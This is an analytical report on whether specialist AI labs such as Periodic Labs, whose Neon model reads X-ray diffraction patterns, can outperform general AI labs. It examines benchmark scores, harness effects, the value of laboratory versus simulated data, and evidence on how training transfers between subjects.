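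Claude models have improved just as fast on Terminal-Bench Science. OpenAI reported 21.4% for Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.6% for the current Fable 5.2. Anthropic also gives scores of 64.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 68.1% for OpenAI's Astra, which is 3.5 points above OpenAI's own figure for Astra. That discrepancy is about as large as Astra's lead over Gemini, so these scores are weak evidence that Astra is the better of the two.

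Open-ended research is harder for AI agents. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a preprint in which agents had six days and $3,000 each to produce research papers. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject".

### General labs at the bench

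Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports the most detailed laboratory result from a general lab. Two Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, with almost no human help after the first prompt. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Success rates ranged from 23% to 35% depending on the model and set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical campaign.

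The comparison with typical campaigns is loose. Claude had up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each multi-target run, a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on protein design, and mostly well-studied targets. It also failed on maltose-binding protein, where none of 90 designs was a confirmed binder. More importantly, Claude did the design work by running publicly available specialist models that generate proteins and predict their structures. It took over much of the work of the expert who normally operates those models, but still needed the models themselves.

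The same post describes a test closer to the work of a materials lab. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one chemical sample and a two-sentence prompt. In under 25 minutes, the model worked out an undocumented file format and measured the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. A general model that can do such work without special training would make Periodic's training on X-ray patterns less valuable. But one routine sample is weak evidence, and a powder with several overlapping crystal structures is a harder case.

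Anthropic has also started to build what a domain lab has. In spring 2026 it formed a biology research group to test whether "general AI models" can speed up discovery, and built the group a laboratory, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). A single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments, an arrangement very close to the one Periodic's founders recommend. In April Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up with eight employees, for roughly $400 million in stock. Anthropic also now runs its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases.

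Google is connecting its agents to robots. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports a closed loop of molecular design and testing that found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (in Chinese), describes a screen in which one molecule appeared better to the system until a control experiment showed that it did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. 张 notes that the set-up is still a research prototype, with scientists reviewing the molecules and supervising the robots. Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026) reports that DeepMind's Co-Scientist, built on Gemini, can now plan experiments and control laboratory equipment, and that DeepMind says it has tested the system on synthesising new materials.

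Nearly all of this work is in biology, where contract laboratories will make and test a protein for anyone who sends a sequence. Solid-state chemistry has no equally convenient service, which gives materials companies some time before general models catch up. The general labs also still build specialised models. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for biological reasoning, and Dotson (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that DeepMind released a new gene-prediction model in November 2026.

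### Unpublished data and the example of AlphaFold

Domain labs reply that a general model can't learn from experimental results that nobody has put online. This is a good response to the examples of Galactica and BloombergGPT, which were trained mostly on text that other developers could also obtain. It is weaker against a general lab that has its own robots or is willing to buy a domain lab. Against such a lab, private data protects a specialist for about as long as a rival would need to repeat the experiments, which could be years for a large synthesis programme and weeks for a small one.

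AlphaFold is their best example of what specialised data can do. DeepMind trained its second version on about 170,000 protein structures, which biologists had determined experimentally over some fifty years. In 2020 it dominated CASP, a blind test of predicting protein structures that had not yet been released. John Moult, who co-founded the test, said it had "largely solved" the problem. General language models have not acquired this ability in the six years since. When Claude needs a protein's structure, it runs a specialist model, just as a human designer would.

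But the structures were public, and a large AI company made the best use of them. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, researchers elsewhere have since reproduced and extended much of the work. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that good experimental data is valuable, but weak evidence that a specialist company can keep the benefit to itself. A materials company also has to create its dataset first, because it has nothing like the fifty years of other people's standardized measurements that AlphaFold started from.

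AlphaFold's remaining weaknesses do more to support the domain labs' case. Moult says that "a whole string" of related problems remains, and researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Most of the structures in AlphaFold's training data show a protein in only one shape. Predicting movement better will probably require new measurements, for general models and domain labs alike.

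## Whether laboratory data beats general scale in its own field

Periodic Labs' first model, Periodic Neon, is the most direct test so far of whether a domain lab's data can beat a general lab's scale. In September 2026 the company announced that Neon had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at identifying what a powder contains from its X-ray diffraction pattern. Its lead over Fable is about 15 percentage points, which is probably too large to be luck. But this is a single task, the software around the models may have mattered more than the choice of model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released newer versions.

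### Why mixed powders are hard to read

The atoms in a crystal form many sets of parallel planes. X-rays scattered from planes a distance d apart reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. Each set of planes therefore produces a peak whose position gives d. Peak heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms, and peak widths depend on the size of the crystal grains and the strain in them. If the powder is pure and well crystallised, a database search will often identify it.

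Furnace products are often mixtures. Suppose a powder contains the intended compound, with atomic planes 2.73 ångströms apart, and a leftover ingredient, with planes 2.72 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With the usual copper X-ray source, the two peaks appear at 2θ angles of 32.78° and 32.90°. Peaks on an ordinary laboratory instrument are often at least 0.1° wide, so these two merge into one slightly lopsided peak. Strain in a single compound could produce much the same shape. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) explains that a powder pattern reduces three-dimensional information to a one-dimensional curve, so different causes can produce similar patterns.

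The number of possible explanations also grows quickly. If a database lists 100 structures that contain only the elements in the furnace, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three.

Analysts test an explanation with Rietveld refinement, which fits a calculated pattern to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

R_wp = 100 × √( Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ),

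where yᵢ is the measured intensity at point i, ŷᵢ is the calculated intensity and wᵢ gives more weight to precise measurements. A low value doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Adding another compound gives the software more numbers to adjust, so the best achievable fit can only stay the same or improve, even if the sample doesn't contain that compound. Wu and Sun also point out that a wrong structure fitted to weak data can score better than an excellent one fitted to precise data. Experts therefore look for unexplained peaks and check that the answer makes chemical sense. A developer who rewarded a model only for a close fit would be teaching it to skip those checks.

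### Neon's score on FrontierXRD

Periodic had a practical reason to start with this task. Liam Fedus said in the October interview reported by 机器之心 that the company's first small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could make sense of, and that they asked for help.

The fullest account of the resulting model, Neon, is 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report. Neon has about 1 trillion parameters. Periodic mid-trained it on academic literature, code and experimental data, then used reinforcement learning, and found that the reinforcement learning worked better after the mid-training. The corpus doubles every month, so about half of it is always less than a month old. The model can keep learning from stored results while new experiments run.

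Neon's final training used 1,300 of Nvidia's H200 chips at its peak. 网易 contrasts this with the more than 100,000 newer Nvidia chips behind Astra, but the comparison exaggerates how little compute Neon's result took. Periodic builds on existing language models, so it did not have to train Neon to read, write and code from scratch. OpenAI also used Astra's chips to train it for law, software and everything else the company sells. The peak number of chips also leaves out how long the training lasted, so it doesn't give the total training compute, which some AI laws use as a threshold.

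It is unclear which base model Periodic used. Its size is a weak clue. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, and other developers have built models of similar size.

The main test, FrontierXRD, has 134 problems that Periodic chose because even experts find them difficult. Every model used Periodic's harness, which supplies scientific tools for the task.

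| Model | Success rate | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic Neon, highest setting | 55.3% | a little over $4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | lower than Neon | a little over $7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 40% | similar to Astra |

Dividing cost by success rate gives roughly $8 per solved problem for Neon and $18 for Fable. The difference would matter to a laboratory that analyses thousands of samples, but it depends on how Periodic priced its own model's computing time.

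According to a heading in the 网易 report, the score rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. The passage below it doesn't identify what scored 2.7%, so that figure can't yet be used as a baseline. If Neon's base model scored 2.7% in the same harness, Periodic's training multiplied the success rate by about 20, which would be the strongest evidence in the whole case. If the 2.7% came from an older model without proper tools, the increase is little evidence of the training's effect.

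Periodic also tested the models on 198 problems from chemical systems (sets of elements that occur together) that it had removed from Neon's training data. Neon still led the frontier models, which is good evidence that it learned something about how to read diffraction patterns and didn't only memorise particular compounds. The company acknowledges that these problems are easier than FrontierXRD, so they don't show how much of Neon's lead on the hardest mixtures depends on having seen related chemistry in training.

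### How much of the lead could be chance

If the 134 problems are a random sample of hard problems of this kind, the standard error of Neon's score is √(0.553 × 0.447 / 134) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 64%.

The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because the 55.3% score is probably an average over several attempts at each problem, which removes some of the luck within each one. A single attempt at each of the 134 problems could not give 55.3%, since 74 solved would be 55.2% and 75 would be 56.0%.

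With Fable at 40%, Neon's lead over it is about 15 points, with a standard error of about 6 and a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 27 points. Because all the models faced the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would usually narrow that interval. Neon's lead over Fable is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison with Astra is less certain. If Astra scored 50%, for example, Neon's lead would be smaller than the standard error.

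These calculations don't account for bias in the choice of problems. If the patterns came from Periodic's own instruments, Neon had the advantage of training on data with the same background noise and small misalignments. That advantage is useful to a company that wants to run its own laboratory, but it would be less valuable to a customer with a different instrument.

### Data, method or harness

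Neon's score could come from its training data (experimental records and other material), its training method (including the order of the stages and how Periodic turns an XRD analysis into a reward), or its harness. To match the data, a general lab would have to run experiments or buy records. It could copy the method once its researchers worked it out, and it could build a harness without training anything.

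Only the harness has its own published comparison. At about the same cost per problem, Periodic's harness had 3.8 times the success rate of a set-up based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with standard XRD tools. Replacing Fable with Neon inside Periodic's harness multiplied the success rate by only about 1.4. If the harness comparison also used Fable on FrontierXRD, Fable would have solved about 11% of the problems with the Claude Code set-up and 40% with Periodic's harness. The change of harness would then have added about 29 percentage points, and the switch to Neon another 15.

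Neon beat Fable and Astra using the same harness, but the harness may have suited Neon better. A model trained with a set of tools has learned their quirks, which gives it an advantage over one using them for the first time in the test. Letting Anthropic and OpenAI build their own harnesses for the same problems would show how much this matters.

Other researchers have shown how far a harness can improve XRD analysis while the language model stays the same. *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) presents Gan Jiang, a system from universities and institutes in China and Britain. After each analysis, the system looks for what went wrong and proposes changes to its stored instructions or code. It keeps a change only if tests show an improvement. According to 网易's *一个会自己改作业的X光分析系统* (2026), the team then froze the improved instructions and tested them on samples the system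 had not seen. The average refinement scores rose with all three software packages:

| Refinement software | Before | After | What the system could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullProf | 46.9 | 72.4 | The whole workflow |
| GSAS-II | 39.0 | 60.0 | Instructions and refinement settings |
| PyWPEM | 31.7 | 38.3 | Instructions only |

The lessons were the kind an experienced technician might pass on. With GSAS-II, for instance, changing several groups of parameters at once made the fit worse, so the system wrote a rule to start from the default settings and change one group at a time. It also learned to check the saved output, because the software had sometimes silently ignored a requested change. This is some of the practical knowledge that Periodic's founders say papers leave out, and Gan Jiang acquired it without using a furnace or further training the language model.

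Wu and Sun's AutoXRD is another harness, and it takes some decisions away from the language model. The model proposes a structured refinement step and predicts what will improve. Standard software carries out the step, and AutoXRD then applies fixed rules to accept or reject the result. For example, it rejects the result if R_wp rises by more than 2% or the predicted improvement doesn't appear. Removing any of its six main components lowered performance.

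In the same work, ten recent general language models took a test that Periodic didn't write, made up of 100 reasoning tasks and 34 complete analyses of measured patterns. They averaged 57.8 points out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 81.1. The models were better at judging whether a finished refinement was acceptable than at choosing the next step or working out how much of each compound a sample contained.

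Sol's 81 points suggest that a good general model with a suitable harness can already handle a fair amount of XRD work, in which case Neon's advantage would be mainly on difficult mixtures. The score is consistent with Neon's lead, because the two tests use different scoring and Periodic picked its problems for difficulty.

Gan Jiang's results show how difficult those mixtures can be. Its developers tested it on 50,000 artificial mixtures of two or three compounds, from three datasets. Given only the pattern, it identified every compound correctly in 22.8% of mixtures from the easiest dataset and 3.1% of those from the hardest, which consists of patterns from real laboratories. When the input also included which elements were present, these figures rose to 69.7% and 8.2%. A laboratory nearly always has this information, because someone weighed out the ingredients. A comparison between XRD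 systems is therefore fair only if they all received the same information about the sample.

### Whether the data has to come from a laboratory

Few measured patterns with known answers are public. opXRD, the collection of real laboratory patterns used in Gan Jiang's test, contains 92,552 patterns, but only 2,179 have labels. A company that makes its own samples and records what went into each one could plausibly pass 2,179 labeled patterns fairly soon.

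Calculated patterns are easier to obtain than measured ones, since a computer can produce one from any known or hypothetical crystal structure. RealPXRD-Solver, built by a group of Chinese researchers, is a narrow generative model, not a language model, that proposes crystal structures from a powder pattern. The researchers trained it on patterns calculated from 6,250,238 theoretical structures, about 2,900 for every labelled pattern in opXRD, and distorted the patterns to imitate the flaws of real measurements.

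If such distortions were realistic enough, a general lab could train its own XRD model without building a laboratory, or let its language model call a system like RealPXRD-Solver as a tool, just as Claude calls specialist models to design proteins. But the opXRD results partly support the domain labs. Models trained on simulated patterns did poorly on measured ones, especially those with high noise or background. A few months of real measurements might therefore be more useful than millions of calculated patterns, at least for messy samples. To test this, a lab could train the same base model twice with the same method, once with Periodic's laboratory data and once with the best simulated data, and compare the two on another laboratory's samples.

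Chemistry has an earlier example of a specialised model that did well without a laboratory of its own. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, released ether0. FutureHouse took a 24-billion-parameter general model made by Mistral and trained it by reinforcement learning, with no additional pre-training on chemistry. The training used 640,730 problems based on experimental results, covering 375 tasks such as predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain or how it smells. The model reasons in English before it answers, often with a molecular structure.

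On molecular design tasks, ether0 outperformed the frontier models of the time, general chemistry models and human experts. So a small model with the right practice could beat much larger ones in its own field, as Periodic's founders would predict. But FutureHouse trained ether0 on results that other scientists had already collected, so its success is evidence for specialised training and good rewards, and only weak evidence that a company needs to run its own experiments. The comparison is also more than a year old, and ether0's rivals had probably had far less practice on these tasks.

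Specialist models could improve substantially on general ones in materials too. On Mat-Pref, a materials benchmark of 10,837 questions, frontier models score between 33% and 54%. With that many questions, sampling error is below one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain the low scores. Laboratory data might raise them, but so might a better harness or a few weeks of training on similar questions, and the benchmark results don't show which would.

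### How long the lead might last

Neon's rivals in September were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 22 points higher than Fable 5.1 on computer-based research tasks. A gain of that size on FrontierXRD would more than erase Neon's lead over Fable, but progress on general research tasks may not improve analysis of overlapping diffraction peaks. Periodic can respond by training a newer base model on its data, which will have grown in the meantime.

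*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer general models, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon (unrelated to Periodic's model), on a benchmark that includes materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall. However, the benchmark provides little evidence about performance in materials science, because its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, or about 19 tasks each. A score of 50% on 19 tasks has a standard error of more than 11 percentage points.

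Another test written by a materials company would not help much either. In November, the Chinese company 元材新界 released FrontierMat, a set of 330 research problems on which its own materials model came first and GPT-6 Astra did poorly, according to 网易's *元材新界发布 FrontierMat* (2026). A company naturally writes tests about the work it has trained its model to do, so two companies each leading on their own test would be weaker evidence for domain labs than one company leading on a test written by someone else. Wu and Sun's benchmark already exists and uses measured patterns, so running Neon on it would be a good start.

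The best evidence would still come from testing the newest base model with and without training on Periodic's data, in the same harness. If the gain stayed about the same as base models improved, the lead would probably last.

Reading diffraction patterns may also be one of the easier parts of Periodic's work for a general lab to copy. Training for it needs no new experiments, so OpenAI or Anthropic could build a similar task. Choosing which compound to make and predicting which heating schedule will produce it would be much harder to copy, because records of failed attempts exist only at the labs that made them. Periodic says that its laboratory works on both problems, but FrontierXRD measures only how well a model identifies the material that results.

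## Whether training on physical science improves a model elsewhere

Training a model on physics problems usually makes it better at mathematics, and sometimes slightly better at coding. No published result shows that training on laboratory measurements has the same effect, so the strong version of the founders' argument, that experiments make a model better in general, has only indirect support.

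Suppose a developer trains a model to make and identify copper oxides. Near transfer would mean that the model also gets better at working with other materials, such as a nitride that never appeared in training. Middle transfer would mean that it gets better at another science, such as working out why a protein won't bind to its target. Far transfer would mean that it gets better at mathematics, coding or long agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps with little supervision. A lab that specializes in chemistry and materials can build a good business on near transfer alone, but its data isn't worth much to a general AI lab unless training on it produces far transfer.

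### Why skills might carry over, and why they might not

The argument that training on physical science improves a model in distant fields rests mostly on shared working habits. Running experiments requires a model to plan several steps ahead, operate instruments through software, detect implausible results and try something else, and programming requires much the same. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, treats these habits as a general skill that a model should learn before it specialises. Training on about 2,000 tasks in artificial software environments raised the model's scores on two outside tests of tool use by 7.8 and 9.8 points, and its maths and coding scores held steady or rose slightly.

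Learning to predict what happens after an action may also carry over to other tasks. In one experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model was trained to predict how a computer's command line would respond to commands. After 100 training steps, it had gained 14.2 points at that task, 11.5 at predicting the responses of software projects, and 11.8 at predicting those of search tools. Predicting the result of a furnace run is a similar task, although a furnace has much less in common with a search tool than a command line does.

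But a model can also learn a strategy that works only where it practised. *Gym-V* (2026) traces its worst losses to "default strategies" of this kind. A model trained on furnace runs might learn that every attempt takes a day, and then be too cautious on software tasks, where a test takes a second. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports mostly modest gains, and a few sharp losses, when agents move to a new environment. After training on BabyAI, a game of simple navigation instructions, one model's score on a simulated shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 because it no longer used the site's permitted actions correctly.

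Gains also tend to shrink as tasks become less like the training tasks. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), agents practised on generated tasks whose mechanism they could not see, which is closer to experimenting than most training is. Average scores rose by 0.63 on unfamiliar tasks of a similar type, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of less similar ones. Scores on a separate test of calling software functions rose by 2.8 points.

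*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) gives little support to the founders' emphasis on acting in the world. Its models, some of them trained by trial and error, learned to build and judge towers of simulated blocks. They did well on the task they had practised, but none reliably managed all the related ones. Skills did not transfer even between placing a block on top of a tower and placing one at its side.

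Training can also make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. The same parameters store what a model has learned about chemistry, French and Python, and a reward for reading diffraction patterns doesn't penalise an update that makes its Python worse. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), the longer a model trained on a single benchmark, the worse it performed on other subjects.

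### Feynman-0 Flash

The most direct test of far transfer from science training came in December 2026 with *Feynman-0 Flash*, from BenchFlow, a company that develops AI benchmarks. BenchFlow took GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on research tasks that physicists had written. The physicists finished the original tasks by the end of July, before three of the five benchmarks that BenchFlow later used were released, so they could not have copied the tasks from those three.

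BenchFlow also looked at earlier reports on training models for science and found that none of them, including Neon's, gave a score on Terminal-Bench, a common test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Those reports therefore couldn't show whether science training had helped or harmed agentic work outside the model's field.

Feynman-0 Flash scored higher than its base model on all five benchmarks. The scores are percentages.

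| Benchmark | Base model | Feynman-0 Flash | Gain | Where the base model's score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (physics research projects) | 1.5 | 7.1 | +5.6 | Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, rescaled to all 56 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks in many sciences) | 4.8 | 10.0 | +5.2 | Artificial Analysis, with a different harness and a third of the time |
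| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general agentic work) | 35.8 | 37.9 | +2.1 | Official leaderboard, with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| SciCode (programming for science) | 51.6 | 56.1 | +4.5 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 89.5 | 89.8 | +0.3 | BenchFlow's own run, in the same set-up |

Only the GPQA comparison in this table uses the same set-up for both models, and it shows a gain of less than one question out of 198. That isn't strong evidence against transfer, because GPQA depends heavily on knowing facts, which practice at research tasks would not add, and the base model already scored close to 90%.

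The gain on Terminal-Bench Science is harder to interpret. The benchmark has 70 tasks, so Feynman-0 Flash solved about seven and the base model between three and four. Artificial Analysis gave the base model eight hours per task, while BenchFlow gave Feynman-0 Flash 24 hours and used a different harness. A better harness had nearly quadrupled the success rate in Periodic's own X-ray tests, so harness and time together could account for the whole gain. However, BenchFlow had trained the model in a harness called mini-swe-agent but tested it in Claude Code, so the model did not have the advantage of familiar tools.

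BenchFlow has better evidence from its own run of the base model in the same set-up. Across all its trials, Feynman-0 Flash solved six Terminal-Bench Science tasks that the base model did not, five of them outside physics. This is the project's best sign of middle transfer, but it rests on only six tasks, and a net figure would have to subtract any that only the base model solved.

The 7.1% score on FrontierPhysics, BenchFlow's own benchmark, represents four tasks out of 56. If the base model's true success rate were 1.5%, it would solve four or more by luck only about 1% of the time. But BenchFlow tripled the nominal time limits there too. If the base model's true rate with those limits were 3%, it would solve four or more by luck about 9% of the time.

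Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the benchmark that matters most for general AI, and Feynman-0 Flash gained only 2.1 points on it over the base model. The base model ran with reasoning effort set to "none", so the difference might be explained entirely by Feynman-0 Flash reasoning more before it acted, if it did. The full GLM-5.3 model scores 41.8%, six points more than the Flash version, without any physics training. On Terminal-Bench Science, however, Feynman-0 Flash scores 10.0% and GLM-5.3 scores 8.1%. Physics training seems to have helped more than a bigger model did on science tasks, but less on general agentic tasks, which is roughly what we would expect if the modest version of the founders' argument is right.

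### Training on one subject and testing on others

Training a small model takes little compute, so researchers can train one copy on each subject and test every copy on all of them. Yang, Wang and colleagues did this in *When Domains Interact* (2026), using a 4-billion-parameter base model and 5,000 problems each in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained during training.

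| Trained on | Maths test (MATH500) | Science test (GPQA) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on science questions raised the maths score by 20.8 points, but the gain can't have much to do with science. Training on logic problems about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth raised the score by even more, and those problems contain no algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model's pre-training had already included a great deal of mathematics, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything brings out the resulting ability. Logic and puzzles, which are probably rarer in pre-training text, improved much less without direct training.

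Part of the gain may be even more superficial. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but every copy started at around 10%, so the base model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Guessing every time would have raised the science-trained copy from 9.6% to 25%, which is 15 of the 27 points it gained. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found the same problem on MATH-500. Its base model scored 13%, largely because it ignored the required answer format. Training on worked examples raised that to 55%, and reinforcement learning added another 10 points.

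Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran a similar experiment with larger models (7 and 32 billion parameters). They used 3,000 examples from each of six domains and trained until scores levelled off, so that learning to follow instructions would distort the comparison less. Much as in the earlier experiment, scores in mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other domains, while logic, reading tables and predicting program output needed training data from their own domains.

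Training on other domains also raised scores far more on easy tests than on hard ones. Scores rose readily on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but much less on competition-level coding and mathematics. A frontier lab has little use for a few more points on short exercises, so this seriously weakens the case for far transfer.

Testing whether training on physical science improves a model elsewhere requires a control group, because training on other material can also raise maths and coding scores. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved maths and coding almost as much as training on maths did. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games barely improved at the games but gained 21.8% on algebra. If a domain lab announced that furnace data had raised its model's maths score by 20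 points, it would need to compare that gain with the gain from training on chat prompts or games.

### Physics problems and stronger models

In *P1*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the format problem by starting from models that could already reason at length. They trained two such models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on 5,065 physics problems, mostly from Olympiads, and compared each with its original version. The maths figure in the table averages the gains on six tests.

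| Test | Gain, 30B model | Gain, 235B model |
|---|---|---|
| Physics Olympiads (exam points, out of about 53) | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| Mathematics | +5.9 | +1.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +1.4 | +2.0 |
| Competition coding (LiveCodeBench) | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Mixed general tasks (LiveBench) | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Physics training improved both models at physics by about the same amount, but it improved the weaker model four times as much at mathematics. The 235B model had little room to improve on two of the six maths tests, where it started above 94%. On the other four, the average gain still falls from 7.2 points for the weaker model to 1.8 for the 235B model. The gain in coding disappears in the larger model. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but if the pattern continued to frontier models, physics data would remain useful for physics and add almost nothing elsewhere.

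Olympiad physics should also transfer well to mathematics, because most of the work after setting up a problem is algebra. But the transfer is uneven. *PhysProver* (2026) describes a model trained to write formal proofs in physics. The model improved on mathematical proofs of medium difficulty but got worse on those from AIME, a hard American school competition. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding physics problems to maths training improved scores in engineering, chemistry and even law, which has little in common with physics. However, combining maths problems into harder ones also helped outside mathematics, so the physics content may not have caused the gains.

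The choice of reward can matter as much as the subject. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training on the same physics problems. Rewarding the stages of the solution as well as the final answer raised the score on AIME 2026 by 10 points, or about three of the 30 problems. If this result holds up, a domain lab's methods could be more useful to a general lab than its data.

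### Transfer between sciences, and forgetting

Middle transfer is more plausible than far transfer, and some developers are counting on it. *SciReasoner* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model trained on proteins, genes, small molecules and materials together. Pre-training used 206 billion tokens, and later stages added 40 million question-and-answer pairs and reinforcement learning. The model handles 103 tasks, such as predicting a material's properties or designing a molecule. It had the best result on 54 tasks and ranked first or second on 101.

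Wang and colleagues conclude that learning across disciplines strengthens transfer. This supports Andy Beam's bet on a single model for all of science. However, the headline scores come from a model trained on all of these disciplines, so they mainly show that one model can learn many sciences. A cleaner test would leave materials science out of the training data and measure how much training on biology and chemistry improves performance on materials tasks. All 103 tasks are scientific, so they provide no evidence about transfer to coding or law.

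To limit forgetting, SciReasoner's developers also included ordinary web text in pre-training to preserve the model's command of language. They criticise earlier science models that used only about 10% natural text and could no longer hold a coherent conversation. A lab that cares only about one scientific field can accept some loss of language ability that a general lab can't.

The order of training has a large effect. In a separate set of tests, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. After further training on maths, it scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A model trained on maths first and then science scored 40.8% and kept its maths ability. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained only on harder maths problems scored 9.2 points lower on HumanEval than one trained on a mixture of easy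 and hard problems.

Mixing subjects seems to prevent much of the damage. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on maths, science and logic together scored 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone, though the mixed model lost about two points in maths. Cheng and colleagues found that training on a simple mixture of six domains worked about as well as training on each domain separately, or better. Forgetting is therefore a weak reason for a general AI lab to refuse laboratory data. A better reason would be that the same training time might improve general ability more if the lab spent it on something else.

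Some developers assume that general skills help with science more than scientific skills help elsewhere. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on both general agent tasks and scientific workflows. Its developers expect the general tasks to teach transferable skills, and the scientific workflows to teach the model to apply those skills under a field's constraints.

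### Whether any of this involves real measurements

No published result isolates the effect of real experimental data on a model's general ability. Feynman-0 Flash was trained on computational research tasks, P1 on exam problems, and the small models on written questions. These tasks all give a quick, clean reward, which a furnace run does not.

The projects that come closest to training on laboratory data have mostly measured its effect on tasks similar to the training tasks. In a guide to training its open Nemotron model, NVIDIA (2026) used a database of experimentally confirmed reactions in which enzymes break down drugs. Training on examples improved accuracy at predicting such reactions by 12%, and reinforcement learning improved it by a further 17%. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), which introduced ether0, is also about chemical tasks, and Periodic has published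 only X-ray results for Neon. *Mat-Pref* (2026) did check whether the model lost other abilities, and reinforcement learning on materials questions left scores on three general science tests almost unchanged.

Simulated data has a better record, at least within physics. For *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated random arrangements of pulleys, blocks and orbiting bodies and calculated how they would move. They rewarded a model when its answer was within 5% of the simulator's. They discarded about 15% of the questions because a model could ignore part of the arrangement and still get the right number. After about 6,400 questions, most of the models had gained between 4 and 8 percentage points on 77 real Olympiad mechanics problems, which is roughly three to six more problems solved. One model also improved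 on two mathematics tests.

If a model can learn to reason about physical systems from a simulator that runs on an ordinary computer, a general lab doesn't need to buy furnaces for that purpose, which weakens the case for domain labs as a source of general ability. To strengthen that case, a model would have to learn something from real measurements that simulations leave out, such as how to react when an instrument drifts or a sample turns out to be contaminated. This skill might transfer to tasks with similar problems, such as debugging a server, but nobody has tested whether it does.

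### An experiment that would answer the question

The test should start from a strong model that already reasons at length and answers in the right format. With a raw base model almost any training raises the maths score, and P1's results suggest that a gain on a weak model may vanish on a strong one. The developer would make four copies and train each with the same amount of compute. Four-fifths of the training would be an identical mixture of maths, coding and office tasks, and only the remaining fifth would differ:

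| Copy | Remaining fifth of the training |
|---|---|
| General | More maths, coding and office tasks |
| Laboratory | The model predicts the outcomes of recorded experiments, and the real measurements determine the reward |
| Simulated | The same experiments, but a simulator's results determine the reward |
| Shuffled | The same experiments, but each has the result of a different one |

The shuffled copy is the most important control. It is trained on the same chemistry, in the same format and at the same length, but without the link between each experiment and its result. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random or wrong rewards improved some models' maths. If the laboratory copy did no better on coding than the shuffled one, the measurements themselves would have contributed nothing to its coding.

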